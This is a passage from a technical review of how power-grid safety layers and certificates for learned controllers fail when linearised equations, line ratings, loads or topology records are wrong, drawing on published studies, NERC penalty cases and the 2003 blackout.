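A certificate from a DC model can therefore cover line loadings but not voltages, which the model assumes are at their nominal values. This limitation also affects training. *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid* (2026) trains a language model to choose which lines to open by imitating a program that uses DC equations. Such imitation doesn't explicitly improve voltages, so the training has a second stage. The AC equations are used to score several candidate plans for each scenario, and the model learns to prefer the plans with better voltages, which makes good voltages more likely but doesn't guarantee them.

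### Why a DC dispatch is never exactly right

Grid operators use optimal power flow (OPF) to find the cheapest generator outputs that serve the load within operating limits. A set of outputs is AC feasible if it satisfies the AC equations and limits. Baker proved that no set of outputs allowed by the standard DC version of OPF is AC feasible. The proof assumes that loads draw fixed active and reactive power, that power flows on at least one line, that the line admittance matrix is symmetric, and that all resistances and reactances are positive.

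In the DC model, the flow from bus $i$ to bus $m$ is exactly the negative of the flow from $m$ to $i$. The flows therefore cancel when the balances of all the buses are added, so total generation equals total load. In the AC model, any line that carries power loses some as heat, so total generation must exceed total load. No set of generator outputs can satisfy both models. Baker also ran 5,000 feasible cases of each model on a 14-bus test grid with varying loads, and the gap in total generation widened as the load rose.

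The theorem covers every DC solution, but it doesn't give the size of the error. Even a one-kilowatt shortfall would make a dispatch infeasible in this sense. A real grid can still run on an infeasible dispatch. Baker notes that the flows always obey physics, and that too little available generation may cause a brownout or an outage. Normally the generators' automatic controls cover the gap. *Optimally Linearizing Power Flow Equations for Improved Power System Dispatch* (2025) describes how the DC outputs become the generators' set points, the generators share the losses, and the AC equations determine where the grid settles.

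So the grid ends up at a different operating point from the one checked with the DC model, and it may be outside the limits. *A Linear Outer Approximation of Line Losses for DC-based Optimal Power Flow* (2021) reports that when a single generator had to cover all the losses of DC dispatches, plain DC led to the largest violations among the methods compared, mainly of generator capacity and thermal limits. The large thermal violations were consistently on lines next to that generator.

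Baker also argues that DC solutions stay infeasible after an adjustment for losses, but this second proof is weaker because it assumes that every entry $G_{im}$ is positive. In the usual admittance matrix, the off-diagonal entries are negative and each row sums to about zero, which removes the contradiction the proof relies on. The conclusion probably still holds for nearly every real grid, because real voltages are not all 1.0 pu. The main theorem doesn't depend on this second proof.

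### The cost of correcting a dispatch

In *Quantifying the Cost of Restoring AC Feasibility for Approximate Optimal Power Flow*, Johnson and Shin (2026) estimate the minimum number of generators that must change their output to make an approximate dispatch feasible under the full AC equations. They rank the generators by how much adjusting each one helps, then solve the full AC problem with only the top few free to change and the rest held fixed. Their estimate is the smallest number of top-ranked generators that lets the grid serve every customer. They applied this method to all the grids in PGLib-OPF, a public library of test cases, under typical operating conditions, leaving out cases where a method failed to converge.

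| Source of the dispatch | Capacity of generators that must adjust | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| DC | 15.6% | 1.10% |
| Two convex relaxations (easier versions of the AC problem) | 17.2% and 16.9% | 0.68% and 0.78% |
| AC, solved to a loose tolerance | 6.1% | 0.42% |

On a grid with 6,515 buses, the DC dispatch needed adjustments at 152 generators and cost 1.95% more than the AC optimum.

The 15.6% is the combined capacity of the generators that have to change, even slightly, not the amount of power that moves. Part of that figure reflects how strict the test is, since even a dispatch from the AC equations, solved a little less precisely, needed changes at 6.1% of capacity. The figures are also best cases, because Johnson and Shin let reactive power and voltages adjust freely, and a control room's rules of thumb will usually do worse. An extra cost of about 1% matches the older estimate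 cited in *Managing power balance and reserve feasibility in the AC unit commitment problem* (2024).

A conventional operator corrects the dispatch before using it, so the DC error mostly costs money. The error becomes a safety problem when a verifier issues a certificate based on the DC equations and nobody checks it against the AC equations afterwards.

Speed used to be the main reason for simplifying the equations. Johnson and Shin cite an AC optimisation with 78,484 buses that takes about 16 seconds on a graphics processor and about 390 seconds on an ordinary processor. A controller that acts every five minutes could wait 16 seconds for one solution, but perhaps not for the thousands needed to cover every possible outage.

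### Which way the linear feeder model errs

LinDistFlow overestimates voltages because the term it drops is never negative and always lowers the far-end voltage. *Power Distribution Network Reconfiguration for Distributed Generation Maximization* (2024) notes the same overestimate. Checking voltages with the model is therefore conservative for the upper limit but can miss violations of the lower one.

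The earlier examples show both effects. Suppose the solar feeder's recorded resistance of 0.04 is correct and its reactance is 0.06. At an export of 1.28, LinDistFlow gives 1.050 pu and the full equations give 1.046, so the error is on the safe side. The neighbourhood line with the simple limiter has the same resistance and reactance, but power flows towards the customers. Its certificate guaranteed at least 0.962 pu, and the full equations give 0.958 at the heaviest load, which is still inside the band. If the limiter had allowed the source voltage to fall to 1.008 instead of 1.02, the certificate would have guaranteed a minimum of exactly 0.950, but the customers could have received 0.945.

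The reported size of the error in realistic grids varies widely. *On the Flexibility Potential of a Swiss Distribution Grid* (2025) compares a linear model with the AC equations over 24 hours of historical operation and finds a mean voltage error of 0.0001 pu. In the reconfiguration study, an optimiser used LinDistFlow to choose switch positions on a 33-bus test grid. The actual voltages differed greatly from the model's, the current on one line reached 115% of its rating, and in another case the power-flow program found no solution.

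These findings are compatible because a linear model is accurate near the operating point it was built around. Far from that point, according to *Error Accumulation using Linearized Models for Aggregating Flexibility in Distribution Systems* (2025), it may violate voltage limits or even produce negative losses. Ordinary operation stays close to the point, but an optimiser can move far from it. A certificate also has to account for the largest error rather than the average.

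Dong, Cui and colleagues (2026) observe in *Data-Driven Successive Linearization for Optimal Voltage Control* that performance guarantees for learned voltage controllers generally rest on linearised models such as LinDistFlow. They expect trouble mainly when local generation is large relative to demand, which is becoming more common as people install solar panels.

### A safety layer without a margin

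Chen, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *SAVER*, built a safety layer on the linear model. At each step, six seconds apart in their tests, the system works as follows:

1. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning reads the voltage and active power at every bus, and proposes a list $\tilde q$ of reactive power outputs for the controllable inverters (the devices that connect solar panels and batteries to the grid).
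2. The layer predicts the voltages with the linear model that Yeh and colleagues use, $v = v_0 + Rp + Xq$.
3. It finds the permitted outputs closest to the proposal:

$$\min_q \tfrac{1}{2}\|q - \tilde q\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \underline v \le v_0 + Rp + Xq \le \overline v$$

4. The inverters apply the result.

Unlike the original safety layer, SAVER allows for several limits being at risk at once, so it has to solve the whole optimisation problem each time, which takes about 0.02 seconds.

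The test used a standard 13-bus feeder, demand data from California and a permitted voltage deviation of 5%. Chen, Shi and colleagues calculated the resulting voltages with the full equations, so the test could reveal linearisation errors. Without the layer, the neural network put 10.82% of voltages outside the limits over 14,420 test samples, and a conventional linear controller put 9.96% outside. With the layer, the network put 0.01% outside, but it used about 19% more reactive power on average than it did alone.

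This is a large improvement, but the abstract says the method "guarantees the system voltages to be within safe bounds", and one or two samples were outside them. Chen, Shi and colleagues suggest that the linear equations may have been too crude, or that reactive power alone may have been unable to bring the voltage back. If the failures were overvoltages, the second explanation seems more likely, because the linear model is conservative for overvoltages.

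The constraint makes no allowance for model error. Chen, Shi and colleagues defend the linearisation by citing work that found it accurate on real data. They acknowledge that a utility may have to estimate $R$ and $X$ from measurements, but leave to future work how much to tighten the limits for errors in those estimates. So the layer makes the modelled voltages safe, but whether the real voltages are safe depends on the errors in the linearisation and in the estimates of $R$ and $X$.

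### Two attempts to carry the error into the limits

*Enforcing Policy Feasibility Constraints through Differentiable Projection for Energy Optimization* (Chen, Donti and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar layer called PROF, short for "projected feasibility", and includes an argument about linearisation error. PROF corrects the action as the last step of the neural network. During training, the network receives feedback through this correction, so it learns what the corrected action will achieve. The layer controls both active and reactive power, and the goal is to waste as little solar energy as possible.

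The researchers tested PROF on a simulated 37-bus feeder with 21 solar installations, calculating the real voltages with the full AC equations every second for a week. The standard rule for inverters, which adjusts reactive power according to the local voltage, broke the voltage limits 22.3% of the time. PROF never broke them in 604,800 steps, although its neural network started with random settings and learned during the simulation. After a day, it was performing almost as well as the linear model allowed. A controller that optimised with the full equations wasted less solar energy than PROF because it could raise the highest voltage to the limit, but it took 1.02 seconds per decision, which was too slow to decide every second. PROF took about 13 milliseconds.

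Chen, Donti and colleagues attribute the perfect record to their linearisation method, which they took from earlier work and which has a bounded error. They write that building this bound into the constraint makes the modelled safe set smaller than the true one. That argument would be sound, but they give no value for the bound, and the printed constraint only requires the linearised voltages to be between 0.95 and 1.05, with no margin. The layer may instead have been cautious without a margin, because overvoltage was the only danger in this test and a linear model of this kind tends to overestimate high voltages. A feeder with heavy evening demand, where the danger is low voltage, would have been a harder test.

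Ajeyemi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Pursue AC Optimal Power Flow Solutions with Feasibility Guarantees*, write the margin out. Their controller starts from measured voltages and uses a linear model only to predict how they will change. An optimisation problem picks the direction in which to adjust the inverters, subject to a barrier condition on the voltages. Since solving that problem at every step is slow, a neural network learns to imitate the solutions. They prove that the true voltages can exceed their limits by at most

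$$m = \epsilon_v + 2E_v + \beta^{-1}\|\Gamma_v\|\,\epsilon^{\text{NN}}$$

where $\epsilon_v$ is the largest measurement error, $E_v$ the largest linearisation error and $\epsilon^{\text{NN}}$ the largest error of the neural network. The matrix $\Gamma_v$ holds the voltages' sensitivities to the controls, and $\beta$ is a tuning constant. The linearisation error counts twice because the proof goes from true voltages to linearised ones and back. Anyone who trains the controller with limits tightened by $m$ gets true voltages inside the original limits, as in the general margin argument.

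The proof depends on the three bounds, but Ajeyemi and colleagues proved none of them for their experiment. They assumed zero measurement error and estimated the linearisation error at about 0.01 pu. For the neural network's error they used its mean squared error on test data, 1.7 × 10⁻⁶, but the proof requires the worst-case error. Their voltage limits are also puzzling. Doubling 0.01, as their formula requires, gives a margin of 0.02 and limits of 0.97 and 1.03. They report limits of 0.9604 and 1.0396, a margin of 0.0104, which is about half the required size.

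They tested the controller on a simulated 93-node grid with realistic demand and solar data. With the original limits, some voltages briefly rose slightly above 1.05 pu. With the limits tightened by half the theoretical margin, there were no violations and the problem stayed solvable in every scenario tested, so the full margin may be larger than necessary. These results are good evidence that tightening works, but they don't guarantee that voltages will always stay within the limits.

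*Generative Autonomous Grid Control* (Shamseldein, 2026) also estimates the error by sampling. A linear formula uses the measured flows to predict how a proposed change in generation will alter the flow on each line. Shamseldein found errors below 1.1% at 300 MW and set a margin of 10.24 MW from 200 random samples. On lines rated between 600 and 1,400 MW, the margin takes up less than 2% of capacity. But even if none of the 200 samples exceeded the margin, that would only show, with 95% confidence, that no more than about 1.5% of similar cases would exceed it.

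### What the repair costs in capacity

The downside of a margin is easy to calculate for the solar feeder. In the table, we assume that the records are right and the real voltage limit is 1.05 pu.

| Equations and voltage limit used | Largest export (pu) |
|---|---|
| Full equations, 1.05 | 1.40 |
| LinDistFlow, 1.05 | 1.28 |
| LinDistFlow, 1.0396 (the margin Ajeyemi and colleagues used) | 1.01 |
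| LinDistFlow, 1.03 (the margin their formula gives) | 0.76 |

Here a margin of about 0.01 pu reduces the exports that LinDistFlow would allow by 21%, and a margin of 0.02 pu reduces them by 41%. The reductions are this large because the controller has only 0.05 pu between the nominal voltage and the limit. On this feeder, both margins are unnecessary at the upper limit, since the linear model was already on the safe side there. An engineer who knows the direction of the error can put the whole margin at the lower limit.

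A better bound on the approximation error also helps. *Synchronized states of power grids and oscillator networks by convex optimization* (2024) proves upper bounds on the error of linear active power flows on each line. In a million random cases on a 30-bus grid, the better of its two bounds was close to the actual error. With such bounds, the error limit is proved rather than estimated from samples, but it applies only to flows, not voltages.

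Engineers can also shrink the error itself. *AC-Network-Informed DC Optimal Power Flow for Electricity Markets* (2024) keeps the DC equations but tunes their coefficients to AC data, which brings the dispatch closer to AC feasibility. Dong and colleagues instead replace the linear model as grid conditions change. Their controller uses its latest measurements to estimate how each voltage responds to each control. It then finds the best action within a limited distance of the current one, applies it, and repeats the process with new measurements. They prove that the controls converge to the neighbourhood of a locally optimal solution of the nonlinear problem, provided that the loads stay fixed during convergence. The proof does not establish that every intermediate step is safe when a passing cloud changes solar output.

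The simplest fix is to check each action with the full equations before applying it. Checking an action is much faster than finding the best one. On the 93-node grid of Ajeyemi and colleagues, a single AC power-flow calculation took 0.021 seconds on average, while a full optimisation took 0.771. A gate that acts every few seconds has time to run this check on a grid of this size, and it needs no margin for linearisation error. It still relies on the utility's records for line impedances, ratings and loads.

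## Wrong line ratings, loads and impedances

A gate that checks actions with the full equations still needs an impedance and a rating for every line and a load for every bus. When the equations are right but these values are wrong, as with the thin cable on the solar feeder, engineers call the error a parameter mismatch.

### How a line gets its rating

A line's rating is the most power it may carry, usually in megavolt-amperes (MVA), a unit that combines active and reactive power. The current passes through a chain of equipment: the conductor, the short jumpers that connect it, circuit breakers, measuring transformers and so on. If item $i$ can carry at most $r_i$, the rating of the whole chain is that of its weakest item:

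$$R = \min_i r_i$$

The conductor's own limit often comes from its height above the ground, because a heavily loaded line heats up, expands and sags. *NERC Facility Ratings Alert Reveals Need for Enhanced Asset Data* (Ethridge, 2016) gives the example of a 1,000-foot span that might hang 35 feet up when someone measures it, but only 25 feet up at its maximum operating temperature. Wind and cold air carry heat away, so utilities keep separate summer and winter ratings based on assumed weather. The rating is too high on a day that is hotter and calmer than they assumed.

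The records behind these calculations can also be wrong. In 2007 an American utility reported two line outages, probably caused by vegetation, and a later laser survey found that 122 of 7,306 spans hung too close to the ground. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which enforces reliability standards, then asked transmission line owners to compare their designs with field conditions. Its alert, *Consideration of Actual Field Conditions in Determination of Facility Ratings* (2010), warned that discrepancies might be "both significant and widespread", and owners reported 50,827 of them.

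Ethridge's employer, the Tennessee Valley Authority, found 342 severe cases on about 14,000 miles of line. More than half involved local power companies' lines crossing its own. When engineers went back to 74 of these crossings, about half were missing from the drawings or differed significantly from them. Some local companies may have built without asking, and in other cases the Authority's staff may have approved the plans and never updated the drawings.

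NERC's *ERO Enterprise Themes and Best Practices for Sustaining Accurate Facility Ratings* (2022) describes other ways equipment records become inaccurate. A crew replaces a part after a hurricane, or a utility takes over another company's lines and keeps the old ratings, and nobody checks the equipment on site. Large utilities also copy the data between several databases. According to Certrec's *Cooperative Energy Noncompliant with FAC-008-5 R6; Received \$20,000 Penalty*, a summary by a compliance company, one utility entered a factor of 1.5 instead of 1.0 for a single piece of equipment. Correcting it cut the line's rating by 18%, from 273 to 223 MVA.

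### What utilities found when they checked

American regulators penalise utilities for wrong ratings and publish the details, so the size of these errors is unusually well documented. The cases in the table come from Certrec's *Florida Power & Light Co. Noncompliant with FAC-008-5 R6*, NERC's *Notice of Penalty* for Avangrid, Certrec's *Exelon Companies Receive a \$1,800,000 Penalty in Violation of FAC-009-1 Standard* and Certrec's *Virginia Electric and Power Company* (2023).

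| Utility | Wrong ratings | Corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Florida Power & Light, transmission | 153 of 1,822 (8%) | All downward, by 0.4% to 93% |
| Avangrid | 119 of 704 (17%) | 54 downward, by 2% to 70% |
| PHI companies (part of Exelon) | 235 of 349 (67%) | 189 downward, by up to 66% |
| Virginia Electric and Power, generation | 41 of 102 (40%) | 13 downward, by up to 33%; 28 upward, by up to 200% |

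The typical error rate is probably lower, because these utilities are not a random sample. In Florida, for instance, the full inspection followed an audit that had found wrong ratings at three of four substations. However, NERC (2020) reports a similar rate, 7.4%, for a New England owner with 869 facilities.

Most of the transmission errors were in the dangerous direction, perhaps partly because $R$ is a minimum over the recorded equipment. Omitting an item from the records can only raise the calculated rating or leave it unchanged. Not every utility's errors followed this pattern. Virginia Electric and Power had left certain cables out of its calculations, but it still had to raise more ratings than it lowered.

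Few of the wrong ratings led to an overload. Avangrid had not exceeded a correct rating in the previous three years, and Florida Power & Light had done so on one line. Twelve PHI facilities had run above 95% of their correct rating over five years, one of them beyond its emergency limit. Conventional operators keep lines well below their limits most of the time, partly to satisfy the N-1 rule, and this margin absorbs many errors.

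A learned controller that pushes towards the limits would have less reserve. In the Florida overload, the line carried 67 MVA more than its correct rating allowed, but it appeared only about 85% loaded because the rating in use was too high. A gate using that rating would have approved the flow.

### Loads and impedances

Loads change constantly, so a controller that plans even one step ahead relies on a forecast. Solar panels not registered with the utility make forecasting harder because the substation meter shows only the net load. When a cloud arrives, demand that the panels had been covering suddenly appears on the grid. A cloud or a hot afternoon also affects many buses at once, which matters a great deal.

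Utilities normally calculate a line's impedance from its length, conductor and tower layout. Checking the result by measurement is difficult. In simplified form, the impedance is the voltage drop along the line divided by the current:

$$Z = \frac{V_1 - V_2}{I}$$

Suppose the voltages at the two ends of a short line are 1.00 and 0.98 pu. If the second meter reads 1% high, it shows about 0.99, and the calculated impedance is half the true value. On a longer line with a far-end voltage of 0.90, the same error makes the impedance only 9% too low. *Transmission line parameter identification using PMU measurements* (2017) also found in simulations that noise distorts the estimates more on short lines. It adds that the advanced meters involved can in principle measure magnitudes to better than 1%, but don't achieve this in the field.

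Calibrating the meters first would help, but one calibration method relies on the recorded impedances. *Online Calibration of Phasor Measurement Unit Using Density-Based Spatial Clustering* (2017) shows that, on a simulated line, a 10% error in the recorded reactance shifted this method's estimate of the meter's voltage error by 0.20 pu, twice the width of a voltage band of 0.95 to 1.05 pu. Independent meters can reveal some wrong impedances, but a utility can't assume that either its meters or its records are right.

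### A guarantee that assumes exact prediction

Rafy (2026), in *TwinGridShield*, measured what wrong loads and ratings do to a safety check. TwinGridShield is a gate for commands that an AI agent proposes, such as opening a line, changing a generator's output or disconnecting some load. It handles each command as follows:

1. It checks that the command is well formed.
2. It predicts the next state, $\hat x_{t+1} = \hat f(x_t, a_t)$, by solving the DC equations on a copy of the grid model.
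3. It releases the command only if $\hat x_{t+1}$ lies in a safe set $\mathcal S$, where the grid is connected, every line is within its rating, every generator is within its limits and not too much load is disconnected.
4. Otherwise it does nothing to the grid and alerts a human operator or a separately certified controller.

In Proposition 1, Rafy assumes that (i) every command passes through the gate, (ii) the equipment executes only released commands, and (iii) $\hat f$ exactly predicts the state variables that $\mathcal S$ uses. From these assumptions, Rafy concludes that no released command produces a modelled next state outside $\mathcal S$.

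The gate releases a command only if the predicted state is in $\mathcal S$. By assumption (iii), the real state matches the predicted state in every respect that $\mathcal S$ depends on, so the real state is in $\mathcal S$ too. Assumptions (i) and (ii) rule out commands that bypass the gate.

Without assumption (iii), we can conclude only that the *predicted* state is in $\mathcal S$, which is true by the definition of the gate. The claim about the real grid therefore depends entirely on exact prediction. This is the strictest form of the coverage premise, and no real grid meets it, if only because the DC equations ignore losses.

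A wrong rating can lead to an overload even if the prediction is exact, because ratings are part of $\mathcal S$ and not of $\hat f$. Suppose the gate correctly predicts a flow of 95 MW on a line with a recorded limit of 100 MW and a true limit of 80 MW. All three assumptions hold and the proposition is true, but the line is overloaded. To guarantee actual safety, the proposition needs a further assumption, that every state in the encoded safe set is really safe. Rafy limits the guarantee to the encoded constraints and says that it doesn't cover incorrect measurements or missing limits.

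### Why the gate scored zero

Rafy tested the gate on the standard 14-bus grid, which has five generators and 20 lines. This test case comes without usable line ratings, so he set each line's rating to 135% of its normal flow, or to 25 MW if that was higher. In each trial, the loads varied at random and a program that chose actions at random replaced the AI agent. For 500 trials, he set the program to choose an unsafe action 84% of the time. It proposed 421 unsafe actions, and the gate released none of them and blocked no safe actions.

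This was a matched-model test, meaning that the gate and the evaluation used the same DC model, loads and ratings. The gate released an action only if the model put the result inside $\mathcal S$, and the evaluation counted a release as unsafe only if the model put the result outside $\mathcal S$. No action can meet both conditions, so the count of unsafe releases would have been zero even if every rating had been ten times too high in both places.

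Rafy says the result verifies only that the program follows its own rule. This check is useful because a reversed inequality or a forgotten limit would have shown up as unsafe releases. He also gives a 95% confidence interval of 0 to 0.76% for the rate of unsafe releases. More trials would narrow the interval but wouldn't show how well the model describes a real grid.

A test can reveal errors in a safety check only where the two use different models, as when Chen, Shi and colleagues tested their linear safety layer against the full equations.

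### Two more tests with a shared model

Malik's tests were also matched-model tests, since the shield and the judge used the same simulator. But the tests included unexpected line outages, which the shield's prediction left out.

Under forced outages on the 14-bus grid, an ordinary learned controller lasted about 50 of 200 steps on average without the shield and 158 with it. Peak loading with the shield still averaged 1.14, even though the shield was set to reject any action that it predicted would push a line above 0.98. A likely reason is that the shield replaced rejected actions with no action, which can't relieve an overload that an outage has already caused. A version with a two-level controller survived all 200 steps with a peak of 0.85. Its shield intervened only once every four episodes, so most of the improvement must have come from the controller.

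These results are evidence that looking one step ahead helps when something unexpected happens, but they don't show what happens when ratings are wrong, because the shield's ratings were always right. The gap between 0.98 and 1 would compensate for a rating overstated by up to 2%.

Malik also moved the controller to a larger grid without retraining, and it again survived all 200 steps. But the shield was given an exact model of the new grid, so only the learned part was tested on an unfamiliar one. The test was also too easy to show much about the shield, because the ordinary controller survived all 200 steps without it.

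The shared model is harder to spot in a study that uses real data. *Contingency-constrained economic dispatch with safe reinforcement learning* (Eichelbeck, Markgraf and Althoff, 2022) describes a safety layer for a house with solar panels, two batteries and a grid connection. The batteries must always hold enough energy for the house to get through an hour if the connection fails. The layer starts with all the charge levels permitted at the end of that hour, finds the levels one minute earlier from which the batteries could reach them, and repeats this 60 times to find which levels are safe now. It then changes the controller's action as little as possible to keep the batteries within those levels.

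Over 50 simulated days, the largest violation was 0.000000061 kilowatt-hours, or about a fifth of a joule. Without the layer's protection against a lost connection, the same controller fell short by up to 0.40 kilowatt-hours. Eichelbeck and colleagues attribute the remaining violation to the tolerance of their numerical solver, and they are surely right. But they measured it as the shortfall from the safe set that the layer itself had calculated, and didn't disconnect the simulated house to see whether it got through the hour.

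Eichelbeck and colleagues used real measurements of the household's consumption and solar output, but they made the forecasts by smoothing those measurements and adding limited random noise. Smoothing removes short peaks in demand, so the real demand might sometimes have exceeded what the layer allowed for, and a simulated disconnection could have revealed this.

The battery figures could also be wrong. The layer assumes that batteries lose 2% of the energy when they discharge. If an ageing battery lost 10%, supplying 3 kilowatt-hours would take 3.33 from storage instead of 3.06. The difference of 0.27 kilowatt-hours is more than four million times the reported violation.

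Eichelbeck and colleagues correctly state in a footnote that their guarantee requires the layer's model, however simple, to over-approximate the real system. Their test shows that the layer follows its model very precisely, but it does not check whether the model meets that condition.

### When the judge uses different numbers

In Rafy's second experiment, the gate's model kept the original loads and ratings, while the judge's model used altered ones. In one version, the true load at each bus differed from the gate's figure by a random percentage, up or down, within a fixed limit. In the other, every true rating was below the recorded one by the same percentage. Rafy ran 1,000 new proposals and left out cases where the grid was unsafe before the action. The table shows the share of truly unsafe actions that the gate accepted.

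| Size of the error | Loads wrong by up to this much | Ratings overstated by this much |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 1.94% | 10.24% |
| 10% | 4.02% | 16.85% |
| 20% | 5.63% | 30.09% |

When the true ratings were 20% below the recorded ones, the gate let through nearly a third of the actions it was meant to block. A 5% error in the ratings weakened the gate more than load errors of up to 20%.

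The gate blocked no safe actions at any error level. With overstated ratings it couldn't have, because a flow within the true rating is always within the higher recorded one. Load errors could have caused false blocks but didn't. If Rafy drew these proposals as in the main experiment, a simple explanation is that the program picked its unsafe actions from the eight most severe available, which are unlikely to become safe when the loads shift a little.

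### Why errors in one direction do more harm

Rafy attributes the difference between the columns to errors cancelling out. In the DC equations, the flow on a line is a weighted sum of the power injected at each bus, so load values that are too high at some buses partly offset values that are too low at others.

Suppose ten loads each contribute a tenth of the flow on a line, and each has an independent error drawn uniformly from −20% to +20%. The standard deviation of the error is 20%/√3, or about 11.5%, for one load, but only 11.5%/√10, or about 3.7%, for the sum of ten, because the errors partly cancel. Half the time, the real flow is lower than predicted. Errors that all overstate the ratings don't cancel. If every line's real limit is 20% below its recorded limit, the gate wrongly accepts every action that brings the most heavily loaded line to between 80% and 100% of its recorded limit,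 unless the action fails another check.

The comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect of rating errors relative to load errors, because every rating was wrong by the full 20%, while the load errors averaged half their maximum. But that can't explain why a 5% rating error did more damage than load errors averaging 10%.

Load errors often share a direction, which is an important difference from independent errors. If a heatwave raises every load by 10% and the generators follow in proportion, every flow in the DC model also rises by 10%. The lines are then as close to their limits as they would be if their true ratings were about 9% below the recorded ones. Rafy tested only independent load errors, so his load column probably understates the danger of a bad forecast.

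His ratings column, however, is probably too pessimistic for an ordinary utility, because he made all 20 ratings wrong. At Florida Power & Light, one rating in twelve was wrong. The size of his largest error is realistic, though, since 49 of the 153 wrong ratings in Florida were more than 20% too high. A more informative test would give the judge a similar mixture of right and wrong ratings and let a trained controller choose the actions. It might do worse than random proposals, because it would send the most power through the lines with the most overstated ratings.

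Rafy suggests safety margins on the ratings, which would block more actions. If no rating is more than 20% too high, a gate that uses 80% of each recorded rating restores the guarantee against this kind of error. In the Florida data, a 28% margin would have covered all but 12 of the 153 errors, but it would also have made 28% of the capacity of 1,669 correctly rated facilities unusable. No practical margin would have covered the rating that was 93% too high.

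Inspecting equipment lets a utility correct rating errors without giving up capacity. NERC's guidance gives the example of a utility that checks a fifth of its facilities each year, covering them all in five. It also recommends a new check after any equipment change, because a part replaced just after an inspection could otherwise leave the rating wrong for years. According to NERC's *Notice of Penalty* (2023), some of the Exelon violations lasted from June 2007, when the rule took effect, until the end of 2022.

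## Wrong network topology

A topology error, such as a wrong switch record, can make an engineer misjudge which voltages a control action affects, whereas a wrong line impedance makes them misjudge how strong the effect is. Local distribution grids are especially prone to topology errors. Yeh and colleagues cite work in which operators reconfigure parts of such grids as often as every hour, to balance loads or because of unplanned maintenance. Much of the new equipment belongs to customers rather than the utility, and enough sensors to track every switch would be expensive.

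### One switch on a small feeder

Suppose a substation supplies three buses. Buses 1 and 2 each have their own line from the substation, and bus 3 is fed through either bus 1 or bus 2, depending on which of two switches is closed. Every line has a reactance of 0.05 pu. The utility's records show bus 3 connected to bus 1, but a crew has moved it to bus 2.

In the linear model, $X_{ij}$ is twice the reactance that the routes to buses $i$ and $j$ share, so the recorded matrix $\hat X$ and the true matrix $X$ are

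$$\hat X = \begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & 0 & 0.1 \\ 0 & 0.1 & 0 \\ 0.1 & 0 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad X = \begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.1 & 0.1 \\ 0 & 0.1 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The third column gives the effect of reactive power injected at bus 3. According to the records, it raises the voltage at bus 1 and doesn't change it at bus 2, but the two effects are actually swapped.

Suppose the voltage at bus 1 is slightly too low, at 0.945 pu, while solar panels hold bus 2 at 1.045 pu. Only the inverter at bus 3 has spare capacity, so a controller that uses the records raises that inverter's reactive output by 0.2.

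| Bus | Voltage before (pu) | Predicted voltage | Real voltage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.945 | 0.956 | 0.945 |
| 2 | 1.045 | 1.045 | 1.055 |
| 3 | 1.000 | 1.020 | 1.020 |

The voltage at bus 1 stays too low, and the voltage at bus 2, which was within its limits, is now above 1.05. The bus with the inverter responds exactly as predicted, so an engineer who tested the inverter there would find nothing wrong.

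Small steps and frequent measurements limit the harm from a wrong resistance, but they help less here. Bus 1's voltage is still low after the first step, so the controller repeats the step, and bus 2's voltage rises to 1.064. In the recorded model, bus 3 has no influence on bus 2, so the calculation does not link the rising voltage to the controller's own action.

Yeh and colleagues measure the distance between two such matrices as the square root of the sum of the squared differences, counting each pair of buses once. By this measure, the wrong switch record causes an error of 0.14, more than half the size of the true matrix. A 20% error in the reactance of the line to bus 3 would cause an error of only 0.02.

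### The outages that stopped a state estimator in 2003

Transmission grids have more meters, and a topology error there often produces readings that no set of voltages can explain. This happened in the American Midwest on 14 August 2003, though no learned controller was involved. A few hours later, a blackout hit an area with about 50 million people and 61,800 MW of load (U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, *Interim Report*, 2003).

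MISO, the organisation that coordinated reliability across much of the region, normally ran a state estimator every five minutes. The results fed a program that checked whether the grid could survive the loss of another line or power station. At about 12:15 the estimator returned a solution with an unacceptably large mismatch. A 230-kilovolt line was out of service, but MISO's model still included it because nobody had yet set up automatic updates of its status. An analyst corrected the record and had a good solution by 13:00. While looking for the problem, he had switched off the estimator's automatic trigger, and he went to lunch without switching it back on.

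At 14:02 a 345-kilovolt line in southern Ohio, Stuart–Atlanta, touched a tree and tripped. PJM, the neighbouring coordinator, was responsible for that line, and MISO's estimator had no automatic link to its status either. At about 14:40 MISO's staff noticed that the trigger was off and turned it back on, but the estimator failed to solve because its model still included the line, while the measured flows came from a grid without it. At 15:09 an engineer suggested that Stuart–Atlanta was the likely problem, but the operator told him, wrongly, that the line was in service. The engineer kept trying to get a solution until about 15:29, when the operator telephoned PJM. After they corrected the line's status, the estimator solved, and the check on further losses ran successfully at 15:41.

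By about 15:46, only disconnecting at least 1,500 MW of customer demand around Cleveland and Akron might still have prevented the blackout, and even that may have been too late. The cascade began at about 16:06.

The investigators' simulations showed that losing Stuart–Atlanta had no significant effect on power flows or voltages in the area where the blackout started. The outage mattered only because it was missing from MISO's model. Without a working estimator, MISO couldn't tell that the loss of one more major line would overload others, so it couldn't warn anyone.

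The blackout also required other failures. The forgotten trigger kept the estimator down for about an hour and a half, as long as the two wrong line records did together. At FirstEnergy, the utility serving Cleveland and Akron, the alarm software failed shortly after 14:14, and nobody in the control room realised for over an hour. FirstEnergy had also lost a large generating unit at 13:31 and had not checked what a further loss would do. After 15:05 its own lines began tripping as they touched overgrown trees.

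MISO's topology error was visible because the estimator flagged a mismatch or found no solution. But on the small feeder, if the utility measures voltages and not loads, the readings can fit either switch position, and a controller can keep using the wrong matrix without any warning.

### A controller for an unknown topology

Yeh and colleagues designed their voltage controller for this situation. It starts with a large set of possible matrices and narrows it down while it operates. As before, the squared voltages $v$ change by $Xu + w$ when the inverters change their reactive power by $u$, with $w$ the disturbance. At each step the controller does the following:

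1. It keeps every matrix $\hat X$ that is consistent with the past measurements. A matrix stays in the set only if the voltage changes it leaves unexplained, $v(t+1) - v(t) - \hat X u(t)$, have never exceeded the bound $\eta$ on disturbances at any bus. The voltages it implies for the grid without control must also be plausible.
2. From this set it picks the matrix closest to the one it used before.
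3. It uses that matrix to choose an action whose predicted voltages are inside the limits by a margin covering disturbances and some model error.
4. It applies the action, measures the result and discards every matrix that the new measurement contradicts.

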